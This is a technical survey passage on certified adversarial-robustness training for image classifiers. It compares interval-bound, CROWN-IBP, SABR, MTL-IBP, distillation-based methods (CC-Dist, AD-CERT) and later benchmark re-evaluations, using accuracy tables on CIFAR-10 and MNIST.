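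Jovanović and colleagues define sensitivity by shifting the first layer's weights by a step δ and writing each output bound as a ratio of polynomials in δ. The sensitivity is the highest degree these polynomials can have. For intervals it is 1, so the bound is piecewise linear and easy for gradient descent to optimize. For CROWN and DeepZ, the numerator and denominator of the slope u / (u − l) both depend on the weights, and every layer combines many such ratios. In a network with five linear layers of 100 neurons each, the paper's formula gives a degree of up to 5.4 billion. This is a worst-case limit, and real losses may be much simpler.

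The table fits this account, since every relaxation except intervals has at least one unfavourable property. But five relaxations are too few to separate the effects of three properties. Jovanović and colleagues tested continuity more directly by loosening the interval bounds on MNIST, and found that frequent jumps can outweigh a gain in tightness. When they widened every interval before a ReLU by 2 on each side, certified accuracy was 73.4%. They then let the extra width vary between 0 and 2 in a sawtooth pattern, which makes the bounds tighter but adds jumps. Certified accuracy rose to 78.3% with few jumps, but when jumps were a thousand times as frequent it fell to 11.3%, about what a network scores by always predicting the same digit.

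They also built new relaxations by recombining the lines of existing ones. Improving one property often worsened another, and none of the new relaxations beat IBP.

In *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) offer a related explanation, in which tightness determines how good the training objective is and smoothness determines how well training can optimize it. Jovanović and colleagues object that the underlying theory assumes a continuous loss and so cannot explain the results for hBox or CROWN.

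Another possible cause is that Jovanović and colleagues used the same relaxation for training and verification, and networks adapt to the bound they train with. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that for a small network trained with IBP, intervals certified 26.66% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, while CROWN, normally much tighter, certified only 17.32%. A fair comparison of training methods needs a verifier that does not depend on either bound.

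### Can smoothing repair the loss?

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) used a complete verifier for every network, and the paradox remained. At 8/255, a small three-layer network had a certified accuracy of 25.72% after training with intervals and 22.97% after training with the CROWN bound (which the paper calls DeepPoly). At 2/255, the figures were 37.69% and 36.72%.

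Balauca and colleagues then tried to remove the suspected causes. Gaussian loss smoothing replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over nearby weights, drawn from a normal distribution centered on the current ones. Averaging turns a jump into a slope and makes narrow dips shallower. They proved that the smoothed loss is continuous and has derivatives of every order. Too little noise leaves the dips in place, and too much flattens the loss until it no longer guides training.

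Computing the average exactly is impossible, so they tested two approximations. One, called PGPE, compares the loss when random noise is added to the weights with the loss when the same noise is subtracted, using 128 noise vectors at each step. It needs no gradients, but some runs took over a week on eight GPUs, even though the networks had only a few thousand weights. With PGPE, the CROWN bound beat intervals at both radii. At 2/255, its certified accuracy of 38.95% also exceeded every result from ordinary training on that network. At 8/255, it certified 22.19%, which beat intervals only because smoothing had reduced the interval result to 21.75%. Ordinary IBP certified well above both at that radius.

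The other approximation, randomized gradient smoothing (RGS), averages the ordinary gradients at two noisy copies of the weights. It is up to 40 times faster, which allowed Balauca and colleagues to train a five-layer network, CNN5. The table compares its certified accuracy with that of MTL-IBP, a method that mixes attacks with interval bounds.

| Network | Radius | IBP (%) | CROWN bound (%) | CROWN bound with RGS (%) | MTL-IBP (%) |
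|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN5, 281,000 parameters | 2/255 | 45.36 | 53.16 | 54.91 | 53.81 |
| CNN5, 1.25 million parameters | 2/255 | – | – | 59.34 | 56.36 |
| CNN5, 281,000 parameters | 8/255 | 29.12 | – | 25.25 | 29.62 |

At 2/255, the tight bound beat intervals by nearly 8 points before any smoothing, and smoothing added less than 2. Together with CROWN-IBP's results at that radius, this suggests that the paradox mainly concerns large radii, the only ones Jovanović and colleagues tested in their main experiments. Looser bounds do more damage in deeper networks because errors build up from layer to layer, which may be why intervals did worse on CNN5 after doing slightly better on the three-layer network.

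At 8/255, the tight bound with smoothing still fell almost 4 points short of IBP, which suggests that a rough loss is not the whole problem. Starting from IBP-trained weights brought it to 29.25%, barely above the 29.12% those weights already had. Balauca and colleagues suspect that a large ball leaves too many ReLUs without a fixed phase, so that a network becomes certifiable only under the strong restriction that intervals impose. If so, the looseness of intervals is partly useful at 8/255. The test is not conclusive, because RGS does not reliably follow the smoothed loss where the original loss jumps, and Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that there may be unidentified causes.

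Their best certified accuracy at 2/255 is still lower than that of MTL-IBP, which used the much larger CNN7. They could not train CNN7 because computing its CROWN bound takes too long.

### Better training for plain IBP

In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues instead kept the loose bound and fixed two problems in how networks train with it.

The first was that the intervals explode in an untrained network. On average, a layer whose neurons each have n inputs multiplies the width of the intervals by n/2 times the average size of a weight. Shi and colleagues therefore chose starting weights with an average size of 2/n, which makes this factor exactly 1. For a neuron with 576 inputs, the average size is about 0.0035, roughly a tenth of the value in the previous section's example.

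They also found that IBP pushes too many ReLUs into the inactive phase. The loss favours inactive ReLUs because their intervals have no width, but they contribute nothing to classification. Batch normalization, which rescales each layer's values to a stable mean and spread, counteracts this by centring the intervals near zero. Earlier certified networks had used it in some layers or none, and Shi and colleagues added it to every layer except the output. While ε was still growing, their loss penalized intervals that widened from layer to layer and an imbalance between active and inactive ReLUs.

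They trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 160 epochs, repeating each setting five times and certifying with intervals alone:

| Training method, 160 epochs | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Mean certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP without batch normalization | 42.92 | 30.57 |
| IBP with full batch normalization | 46.20 | 32.99 |
| The same with new starting weights | 45.41 | 32.37 |
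| The same with new starting weights and both penalties | 48.28 | 34.42 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion and full batch normalization | 41.24 | 30.33 |

Batch normalization accounts for more than half of the gain. The new starting weights slightly lowered accuracy on their own and helped only when combined with the penalties.

The best of the five runs certified 34.97%, and the mean was 34.42%. Earlier papers mostly reported a single run, so the mean is the safer figure to compare with the 33.38% that Xu and colleagues reached at this radius with CROWN-IBP and loss fusion. Their network needed 2,000 epochs and about 58 GPU-hours, while the improved IBP needed under three GPU-hours. CROWN-IBP's poor result in the table is partly due to the short schedule, since Shi and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP with loss fusion usually needs a longer one. Two methods published at about the same time did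 equally well after longer training. A CROWN-IBP variant with a modified activation function certified 34.92%, and a network built from a different kind of neuron certified 35.10%.

The best run's accuracy on unaltered images was 48.94%, slightly below the 49.49% of Gowal and colleagues' original IBP network.

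## What did combining attacks with interval bounds add?

With better training, plain IBP reached just under 49% clean accuracy at 8/255. The best adversarially trained network reached about 79%, but its certified accuracy was close to zero. From 2020 onwards, researchers combined adversarial training with IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, these hybrid methods raised both certified and clean accuracy by roughly ten points over IBP and CROWN-IBP. At 8/255, they raised clean accuracy by about five points but certified accuracy by less than one.

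### Why a training loss can be unsound

IBP and CROWN-IBP minimize an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low enough loss on an image proves that the network is robust on that image. The loss of a hybrid method is unsound because it can fall below the worst-case loss, so a low value does not rule out a successful attack.

The certificate stays sound even if the training loss is unsound, because the verifier computes its own bounds over the whole ball from the finished weights. Those bounds hold however the network was trained, though an unsound loss may produce a network with few certified images.

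In the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, the margin h₁ − 2h₂ falls to −0.1 at the point (0.7, 0.2), which is within radius 0.2 of the input (0.5, 0.4), so the network is vulnerable. Training might use an attack that takes one large step from a random starting point. If x₁ is smaller than x₂ at the start, the step lowers both inputs and ends at (0.3, 0.2), where the margin is 0.3, so the network looks safe. The interval bound on the margin is −0.5, which is too pessimistic. A loss that mixes the two values may come out too low, but no sound verifier can certify this input, because any valid lower bound is at most −0.1.

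Hybrid training makes verification harder. On an IBP network at 8/255, interval bounds certify almost as many images as an exact solver does, whereas a hybrid network usually needs branch and bound. Hybrid training also makes it harder to choose among saved versions of a network, because the lowest training loss no longer indicates the most robust one. Melis and colleagues therefore average the weights from several points in training.

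### Attacks inside a relaxation

Balunović and Vechev introduced COLT, an early hybrid method, in 2020. COLT attacks neuron values partway through the network, rather than pixel values as an ordinary attack does. It passes the ball through the early layers with a zonotope relaxation, which yields a region containing every combination of values those layers can produce from the ball. It then searches this region for the point with the highest loss and trains the later layers on that point. Training proceeds in stages, each starting from a deeper layer.

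Some points in the region don't correspond to any real image. Training on them is still useful because a verifier that uses the same relaxation cannot rule them out.

COLT certified 60.5% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 with a clean accuracy of 78.4%, both more than 6 points higher than CROWN-IBP, according to the comparison in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023). At 8/255, however, COLT certified 27.5%, almost 6 points less than CROWN-IBP.

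IBP-R (2022) had the same weakness. It runs attacks over a ball larger than the target one and adds a penalty for every ReLU whose input can be negative or positive. If the input's bounds are l and u, the penalty is proportional to u × (−l), which is twice the area of the triangle in Wong and Kolter's relaxation. IBP-R's certified accuracy was 61.97% at 2/255 and 27.87% at 8/255.

### SABR: intervals on a small box

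Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, introduced the first hybrid method that did well at both radii. Their method, SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), applies interval bounds to a small part of the ball. For each training image it takes three steps:

1. Run a PGD attack over the whole ball and keep the point with the highest loss.
2. Draw a box of radius λε around that point, where λ lies between 0 and 1. If the box would stick out of the ball, shift its centre inwards until it fits.
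3. Pass intervals for this box through the network and compute the usual worst-case cross-entropy from them.

When λ is 1, the box fills the ball and SABR is the same as IBP. As λ approaches 0, the box shrinks to a point and SABR becomes adversarial training.

In the two-neuron example, λ = 0.2 gives a box of radius 0.04. If the attack finds the worst point, (0.7, 0.2), the centre of the box moves to (0.66, 0.24). The interval bound over this box is −0.18, far closer to the true smallest margin of −0.1 than the bound of −0.5 for the whole ball. If the attack stops at (0.3, 0.2) instead, the bound is 0.14 and the loss does not reflect the vulnerability. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that SABR does not generally give a sound bound for the whole ball.

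Shrinking the box reduces the looseness of the bounds more than proportionally. In trained networks, most ReLU inputs are negative. The ReLU turns a narrow interval around a negative number into zero, but an interval wide enough to reach above zero keeps some of its width. Müller and colleagues proved that if the centres of the intervals are more often negative than positive, the average width after a ReLU grows more than proportionally with the width before it. Across whole networks, they observed growth that looked exponential in the size of the box.

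The resulting networks fall between IBP-trained and adversarially trained ones. Müller and colleagues used interval bounds to estimate how many ReLUs could switch between active and inactive under perturbations of up to 2/255. The share was 1.18% for an IBP network, 3.67% for a SABR network and 65.5% for an adversarially trained one. On single inputs, 26.2% of ReLUs were active in the IBP network, 35.9% in the SABR network and 36.5% in the adversarially trained one. SABR thus kept most of the active neurons that IBP switches off, while leaving few ReLUs for a verifier to split.

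SABR's training signal also conflicts less with clean accuracy than IBP's does. Müller and colleagues compared the gradient of each method's robust loss with the gradient of the ordinary loss on unaltered images. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction, was 0.81 for SABR and 0.56 for IBP.

*Certified Training: Small Boxes Are All You Need* compared three verifiers on 1,000 test images, using networks trained with λ between 0.0125 and 1. At λ = 1, the choice of verifier made little difference. As λ fell, the number of images that interval bounds could certify dropped quickly, even though training had used interval bounds. With branch and bound, certified accuracy first rose because the networks became more accurate, then fell when λ became too small to keep them verifiable. With a linear relaxation and no branching, certified accuracy fell more slowly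 than with interval bounds, but it never rose as the networks improved. The gains from SABR therefore depended on progress in verification as well as in training.

### TAPS and STAPS: intervals first, then an attack

*TAPS* (2023) attacks partway through the network, as COLT did, but uses intervals in place of zonotopes. It splits the network in two and propagates the whole input ball through the first part with interval bounds, which produces a box of possible neuron values at the split. A PGD attack then searches that box for the point where the second part has the highest loss. The two errors partly cancel because the intervals overestimate the worst-case loss and the attack underestimates it.

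The two parts are hard to train together because the attack returns a single point, and the ordinary gradient does not show how the first part should change its box to make that point less harmful. *TAPS* solves this with a gradient connector, a rule that passes the gradient from the attacked point back to the limits of the box.

STAPS is TAPS with SABR's small box as its starting region. Both TAPS and STAPS need more computation than SABR because they attack the second part of the network once for every class, or ten times per image on CIFAR-10, according to the breakdown of computation by Melis and colleagues.

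*TAPS* reports that its loss approximates the worst-case loss much more precisely than earlier methods, and credits its results to this precision. De Palma and colleagues found evidence against this explanation, although it seems plausible because robust training aims to minimize the exact worst-case loss.

### Expressive losses: CC-IBP and MTL-IBP

De Palma and colleagues proposed that the successful methods have a simpler property in common, which they call expressivity. Suppose a loss has an adjustable coefficient α between 0 and 1. It is expressive if it meets these conditions:

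- For every α, the loss is at least the loss under attack and at most the loss from the bounds.
- It increases continuously with α.
- It equals the loss under attack at α = 0 and the loss from the bounds at α = 1.

SABR meets the definition with λ as α. If expressivity is what matters, then much simpler formulas should work equally well. De Palma and colleagues tested three of them, all with interval bounds. CC-IBP (for "convex combination") averages the margins and then computes the loss:

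L = cross-entropy of [(1 − α) × margins under attack + α × interval bounds on the margins]

MTL-IBP (for "multi-task learning") computes the two losses first and then averages them:

L = (1 − α) × loss under attack + α × loss from interval bounds

Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses, which amounts to multiplying powers of them:

L = (loss under attack)^(1 − α) × (loss from interval bounds)^α

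In the two-neuron example with the weak attack, the margin under attack is 0.3 and the interval bound is −0.5. With two classes, the cross-entropy of a margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)), so the loss under attack is 0.554 and the interval loss is 0.974. With α at 0.2, the MTL-IBP loss is:

0.8 × 0.554 + 0.2 × 0.974 = 0.638

The true worst-case loss is 0.744, so this value is too low. It is also below log 2 (0.693), the level under which a sound loss would prove robustness. Raising α to 0.5 gives 0.764, slightly above the true value. At α = 0.2, CC-IBP uses an averaged margin of 0.14 and gives 0.626, while Exp-IBP gives 0.621. De Palma and colleagues proved that, for cross-entropy, neither can exceed the MTL-IBP loss at the same α.

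The best α differs widely between radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues use 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.004 for MTL-IBP, and they set SABR's λ to 0.01. At 8/255 they use 0.5 for the first two and 0.7 for SABR. The hybrid losses therefore stay close to adversarial training at the small radius and are much closer to IBP at the large one. De Palma and colleagues link this to branch and bound being less effective against larger perturbations, which makes certification depend more on the training loss. The similarity to IBP at 8/255 also fits the small certified gains over IBP at that radius.

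To test whether precision matters, De Palma and colleagues trained CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR networks on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images, using five values of α at each radius. They approximated the worst-case loss on 100 of the held-out images with the bound that branch and bound reached after 15 seconds per margin. They then looked for the network with the lowest sum of this loss and the clean loss.

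The best network was not necessarily the one whose training loss came closest to the branch-and-bound loss. Training losses that overshot it gave better results at 2/255, as did losses that undershot it at 8/255. The result at 2/255 is stronger evidence against the idea that a more precise loss trains a better network, because the branch-and-bound loss is never below the true worst-case loss, so a training loss that overshoots it also overshoots the true value. The comparison used only 100 images, but the pattern held for three different losses.

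Training details matter as well as expressivity. In 2021, Fan and Li had trained a network with the MTL-IBP formula at α = 0.5, as a baseline for their own method. At 8/255, interval bounds certified 26.22% of images for that network and 34.61% for De Palma and colleagues' MTL-IBP network with the same α. De Palma and colleagues attribute the difference to Fan and Li's staged training, which resembles COLT's, and to their own use of the starting weights and penalties that Shi and colleagues had since introduced. Training details therefore made a difference of about 8 points with the same formula, far more than any change of formula since SABR.

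### How large were the gains from 2022 to 2023?

The table shows the published CIFAR-10 results. SABR's gains are over the best earlier ReLU networks in Müller and colleagues' comparison, which were IBP-R at 2/255 and Shi and colleagues' IBP at 8/255. The other gains are over SABR. At 2/255, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP are compared with a wider SABR network that had 63.28% certified accuracy.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 (%) | Certified, 2/255 (%) | Certified gain (points) | Clean, 8/255 (%) | Certified, 8/255 (%) | Certified gain (points) |
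|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 79.24 | 62.84 | +0.87 | 52.38 | 35.13 | +0.16 |
| STAPS | 79.76 | 62.98 | +0.14 | 52.82 | 34.65 | −0.48 |
| CC-IBP | 80.09 | 63.78 | +0.50 | 53.71 | 35.27 | +0.14 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 | 63.24 | −0.04 | 53.35 | 35.44 | +0.31 |

Each step in certified accuracy is smaller than one point and was measured on single networks. At 8/255, SABR certifies 16 more images in 10,000 than IBP, while Shi and colleagues' best IBP run certified 55 more than their average. SABR's gain of more than 3 points in clean accuracy at that radius is much less likely to be due to chance.

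The verifiers also differed. Müller and colleagues used a recent branch-and-bound verifier for SABR but copied the other methods' results from earlier papers. De Palma and colleagues also compared their networks with published figures, and tuned α and other settings directly on the test images. They say this tuning seems to be standard practice, but it tends to make results look slightly better than they would on new images.

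De Palma later retrained three of these methods with the same code and verifier, which allows a fairer comparison. The certified accuracies below are means over six runs for CC-IBP and four for the others, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Certified, 2/255 (%) | Certified, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SABR | 63.54 ± 0.46 | 35.16 ± 0.29 |
| CC-IBP | 63.51 ± 0.25 | 34.89 ± 0.39 |
| MTL-IBP | 63.21 ± 0.13 | 35.06 ± 0.47 |

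The intervals overlap at both radii, so these runs do not show which of the three methods is best. This supports De Palma and colleagues' view that the exact formula matters little. Most of the progress at 2/255 therefore came from combining attacks with bounds, which COLT had already done in 2020, and later refinements added much less.

At 8/255, a different architecture still had higher certified accuracy than all of them. SortNet, a 2022 network whose outputs can never change by more than its inputs do, reached 40.39% certified accuracy and 54.84% clean accuracy.

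### CC-Dist: matching a robust teacher's features

Two methods from 2026 add knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. In both methods, the teacher is an adversarially trained CNN7, which is more accurate than a certified network but almost impossible to verify. The student has the same architecture.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a distillation term to the CC-IBP loss. It compares features, the neuron values that enter the last layer:

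L = CC-IBP loss + β × sum over features of max[(low − t)², (high − t)²]

Here t is the teacher's value for a feature on the unaltered image, and low and high are limits on the student's value. Each limit is a weighted average of the student's value on the attacked image, with weight 1 − α, and the corresponding interval limit, with weight α. The term penalizes the limit farther from the teacher's value. De Palma sets β to 5 divided by the number of features, so the term is five times the average squared distance across features.

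He trained CC-Dist and CC-IBP six times each with the same code and verifier. The table gives means and 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 2/255 | 79.83 ± 0.29 | 69.03 ± 0.31 | 63.51 ± 0.25 |
| CC-Dist | 2/255 | 81.59 ± 0.15 | 70.62 ± 0.17 | 64.43 ± 0.24 |
| CC-IBP | 8/255 | 54.13 ± 0.32 | 36.06 ± 0.42 | 34.89 ± 0.39 |
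| CC-Dist | 8/255 | 55.18 ± 0.25 | 36.40 ± 0.35 | 35.05 ± 0.50 |

At 2/255, CC-Dist improved all three measures, and none of the confidence intervals overlap. Its certified gain of 0.92 points is the best-supported gain since COLT, because De Palma repeated both methods under the same conditions. At 8/255, only the gain in clean accuracy is clear. The certified gain of 0.16 points is well within the spread between runs.

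Distillation had a similar effect on other methods. At 2/255, over four runs each, it raised SABR's mean certified accuracy by 0.79 points and MTL-IBP's by 0.88, although the confidence intervals for SABR overlap. At 8/255, both means fell slightly.

However, De Palma trained several teachers and chose among them by how well the resulting CC-Dist networks performed, again on the test images. CC-IBP has no teacher, so it could not benefit from this selection. On CIFAR-10, though, he took α from the earlier CC-IBP experiments and did not retune it for either method.

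The teacher has to be robust. At 2/255, when De Palma used a teacher with standard training, the student's clean accuracy hardly changed, at 81.48%, but its certified accuracy fell to 62.52%, about a point below CC-IBP without a teacher. The interval bounds in the distillation term seem less important at this radius. Certified accuracy was 64.22% when the term compared only features on attacked images and 64.50% when it compared only features on unaltered images, against 64.60% for the full method in the same comparison. These are single runs, so the differences among the three may be noise.

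Distillation added little to the training time on CIFAR-10 but made the networks slower to verify. De Palma estimates that checking the test set at 2/255 takes about 30 hours for CC-Dist and 20 for CC-IBP.

### AD-CERT: matching a robust teacher's probabilities

Melis and colleagues kept the teacher but compared outputs instead of features. Their method, AD-CERT, has this loss:

L = (1 − α) × KL(teacher on unaltered image ‖ student on attacked image) + α × loss from interval bounds

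KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. The formula is the same as MTL-IBP's, except that under attack the student has to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for all classes instead of giving the correct class a probability of 1.

Matching the teacher's probabilities gives the student a finite target for the margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the others. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows, so adversarial training with it always favors a larger margin. If the teacher assigns 80% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", the KL term is lowest when the student's cat score exceeds its dog score by log 8, about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that having a finite target makes the attack half of the loss smoother.

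This works only if the student is trained on attacked images. Melis and colleagues trained students at 2/255 without any interval term. A student trained to match the teacher only on unaltered images classified 30.72% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, compared with the teacher's 72.41%. A student trained to match the teacher on attacked images reached 73.62%.

AD-CERT's loss does not fully meet the formal definition of expressivity, because its KL term can be smaller than the loss under attack. The method's results suggest that a loss can work well without fully meeting that definition.

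In the main comparison, AD-CERT had slightly higher certified accuracy than the published CC-Dist results, but lower clean accuracy. At 2/255, AD-CERT had 65.08% certified and 79.21% clean accuracy, compared with 64.60% and 81.55% for CC-Dist. At 8/255, AD-CERT had 35.84% certified and 53.69% clean accuracy, compared with 35.52% and 55.13% for CC-Dist.

Melis and colleagues repeated their training with three random seeds at 8/255 only. Certified accuracy was 35.78 ± 0.15% for AD-CERT, 35.05 ± 0.90% for MTL-IBP and 34.68 ± 0.32% for CC-Dist. AD-CERT's lead over CC-Dist is clear in these runs, but its lead over MTL-IBP is smaller than the spread of the MTL-IBP results.

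Some of AD-CERT's advantage may come from the softer targets rather than the teacher's robustness. In single runs at 8/255, AD-CERT certified 35.85% with a robust teacher and 35.37% with a standard-trained one, while CC-IBP certified 34.80%. About half of the gain over CC-IBP therefore remained without a robust teacher.

### How far ahead is AD-CERT?

Melis and colleagues also ran AD-CERT and CC-Dist in one setup, with the same teacher, training code, settings and verifier:

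| Method | Radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.21 | 68.38 | 65.20 |
| CC-Dist | 2/255 | 81.04 | 69.97 | 59.80 |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.49 | 36.46 | 35.60 |
| CC-Dist | 8/255 | 54.32 | 35.69 | 34.55 |

The 5.40-point gap between AD-CERT and CC-Dist at 2/255 is far larger than the differences among SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP in De Palma's runs, but most of it comes from a poor result for CC-Dist. CC-Dist's 59.80% is 4.63 points below the mean of De Palma's six runs, while AD-CERT's 65.20% is only 0.77 points above it. The CC-Dist network withstood AutoAttack almost as often as De Palma's networks did, but it was certified on fewer images. It withstood the attack without a certificate on about 10% of images, compared with about 6% in De Palma's runs.

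Melis and colleagues ran CC-Dist with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and they acknowledge that further tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher could narrow the gap. They point out that the most important shared settings match De Palma's and that the main remaining difference is the teacher. But when they tested four teachers at 8/255, CC-Dist's certified accuracy varied only from 33.75% to 34.81%, so the teacher probably does not explain the whole shortfall, though its effect could be larger at 2/255. The two papers also used different verification software and time limits.

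De Palma had reached the opposite conclusion, that matching features works better than matching outputs. When he replaced the feature term in CC-Dist with one that compared outputs, certified accuracy at 2/255 fell from 64.60% to 63.65%, barely above CC-IBP. But his version compared the teacher's outputs with CC-IBP's mixture of attacked margins and interval bounds, whereas AD-CERT keeps the bounds out of the distillation term. Because the two experiments matched outputs in different ways, neither isolates the choice between outputs and features.

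## How much of the reported progress survives equal tuning and verification?

CC-Dist's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was almost 5 points lower when Melis and colleagues ran it than in De Palma's own paper. That difference is larger than the gain in certified accuracy from any new method at this radius since COLT in 2020. Two groups have therefore rerun the main methods under equal conditions, and they found that older methods can do much better than their published results. At 2/255, better tuning and verification of CROWN-IBP account for about 7 of the 11 points between its published result and AD-CERT's. New methods look considerably more valuable when clean accuracy is counted too. At 8/255, certified accuracy has barely changed since 2021.

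### Why published figures are hard to compare

Training and verifying these networks can take days, so researchers often copy earlier results instead of rerunning the methods. Mao and colleagues object that the copied results come from different verifiers, time limits and training schedules, and that authors tend to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with.

Switching from incomplete to complete verification has the largest effect of any verifier change. Zhang and colleagues verified their CROWN-IBP network at 2/255 with a linear bound and no branching. On a CROWN-IBP network that Mao and colleagues trained, such a bound certified 54.86% of the images and a complete verifier certified 57.11%.

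The choice between two complete verifiers matters far less. Mao and colleagues ran MN-BaB and OVAL, the two that most of the recent papers use, on the same 10,000 images at 2/255. Both certified 6,436 images, neither certified 3,549, and they disagreed on only 15. Time limits also have a modest effect. Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and recovered nearly the same ranking of networks, while the verification time for their SABR networks at 2/255 fell from 1,585 to 227 hours. Longer limits still raise certified accuracy a little, which gives papers that use them a small advantage.

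Programming errors are harder to spot. Mao and colleagues found two common mistakes in how certified training code handles the statistics for batch normalization, which are the mean and spread of a layer's values over a batch of images:

- When a batch is too large for memory, programs process it in parts and add up the gradients. Some code normalized each part separately, which removed much of the benefit of a large batch.
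- Some code changed the statistics within a single training step, so the ordinary loss and the robust loss came from slightly different networks. This prevented researchers from combining the two losses properly.

Mao and colleagues note that readers could find these mistakes only by studying the code itself.

Papers also tend to report one figure per method, and Mao and colleagues say this is often the best of three training runs. If results are normally distributed, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. For most of these methods, that would add a few tenths of a percentage point, as much as some of the reported gains.

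Each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and researchers disagree about which balance to report. Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy alone, while De Palma and colleagues tuned for the sum of the two. Most papers do not state the criterion they used.

### CTBench: one library for every method

*CTBENCH* put six certified training methods and two forms of adversarial training into one code library. It trained CNN7 with every method, using one fixed random seed and the same number of epochs at a given radius. It tuned each method separately, including the strength of a penalty on large weights, the weight on the ordinary loss and, at 2/255, the radius used in training, but kept some published values to limit the search. To verify an image, it tried interval bounds first, then a linear bound, and finally MN-BaB for up to 1,000 seconds.

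The table compares the published certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 with new results. It also gives the mean and standard deviation over three seeds for each setting.

| Method | Published, 2/255 (%) | CTBench, 2/255 (%) | Three seeds, 2/255 (%) | Published, 8/255 (%) | CTBench, 8/255 (%) | Three seeds, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 52.85 | 55.99 | 55.32 ± 0.68 | 34.97 | 35.28 | 34.99 ± 0.28 |
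| CROWN-IBP | 53.97 | 57.11 | 56.69 ± 0.58 | 33.38 | 32.59 | 32.49 ± 0.18 |
| SABR | 62.84 | 63.61 | 63.62 ± 0.22 | 35.13 | 35.34 | 34.97 ± 0.62 |
| TAPS | 61.56 | 61.27 | 61.37 ± 0.09 | 35.10 | 35.25 | 34.89 ± 0.40 |
| STAPS | 62.98 | 64.21 | 63.96 ± 0.27 | 34.65 | 35.11 | 35.32 ± 0.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 63.24 | 64.41 | 64.00 ± 0.37 | 35.44 | 35.41 | 35.23 ± 0.18 |

At 2/255, the two oldest methods gained the most, at just over 3 points each. MTL-IBP's lead over IBP shrank from 10.39 to 8.42 points, so most of the hybrid methods' advantage remained. At 8/255, that lead shrank from 0.47 to 0.13 points, or 13 images in 10,000.

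The gap between IBP and the best newer methods also shrank on MNIST at a radius of 0.3. In the published results, IBP left 690 of the 10,000 test images uncertified and the best newer methods left 638, so IBP left 8.15% more. In CTBench, the figures were 620 and 605, so IBP left 2.48% more.

Mao and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of better code from that of better settings, because their repair of batch normalization allowed settings that would not have worked before. They give one example where a partial split is possible, IBP on MNIST at 0.3. The published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The same settings gave 93.18% in the new code, and tuning raised this to 93.80%, so almost all of the gain came from tuning.

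Most of the gains in certified accuracy at 2/255 also came with lower clean accuracy. SABR's certified accuracy rose by 0.77 points over the published figure, but its clean accuracy fell from 79.24% to 77.86%. Measured by the sum of clean and certified accuracy, five of the six methods did slightly worse in CTBench than in their original papers, and only IBP improved. Part of the benchmark's apparent progress therefore comes from trading clean accuracy for certified accuracy.

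### Comparing whole trade-offs

Kaulen and colleagues responded to this problem by comparing the methods' Pareto fronts. A method's front is the set of its networks that none of its other networks beats on both clean and certified accuracy.

To find the fronts, Kaulen and colleagues used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings to try. For each method and radius, they ran three searches of 100 trials each. The searches covered the learning rate, the optimizer, the length of each training phase, the training radius and each method's own parameters. Running a complete verifier on every network would have taken too long, so the searches used incomplete verifiers. They then ran a complete verifier, αβ-CROWN, on the networks along each front, except near-duplicates, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

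The table shows the two ends of each front on CIFAR-10. The searches excluded networks below a minimum clean and certified accuracy, so the fronts do not reach adversarial training.

| Method | Radius | Highest certified (%) | Clean accuracy there (%) | Highest clean (%) | Certified accuracy there (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2/255 | 55.99 | 69.18 | 75.26 | 54.29 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2/255 | 60.94 | 76.33 | 79.49 | 54.13 |
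| SABR | 2/255 | 64.49 | 79.90 | 83.10 | 60.03 |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 64.61 | 79.10 | 81.54 | 62.82 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 35.35 | 50.98 | 62.20 | 28.33 |
| CROWN-IBP | 8/255 | 34.78 | 49.73 | 61.43 | 28.72 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 34.96 | 54.93 | 59.12 | 28.68 |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 35.74 | 51.87 | 58.82 | 32.55 |

CROWN-IBP changed most, with its certified accuracy at 2/255 rising from the published 53.97% to 60.94% and its clean accuracy from 71.52% to 76.33%. One likely reason is how κ, the weight on the ordinary loss, was set. Gowal and colleagues lowered κ gradually during training, but later work mostly trained on the certified loss alone after the first epochs. The best CROWN-IBP network in the new search started with κ at 0.85, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that researchers should not have abandoned the gradual transition. Kaulen and colleagues also trained CROWN-IBP without loss fusion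 on CIFAR-10 because this generally gave better results.

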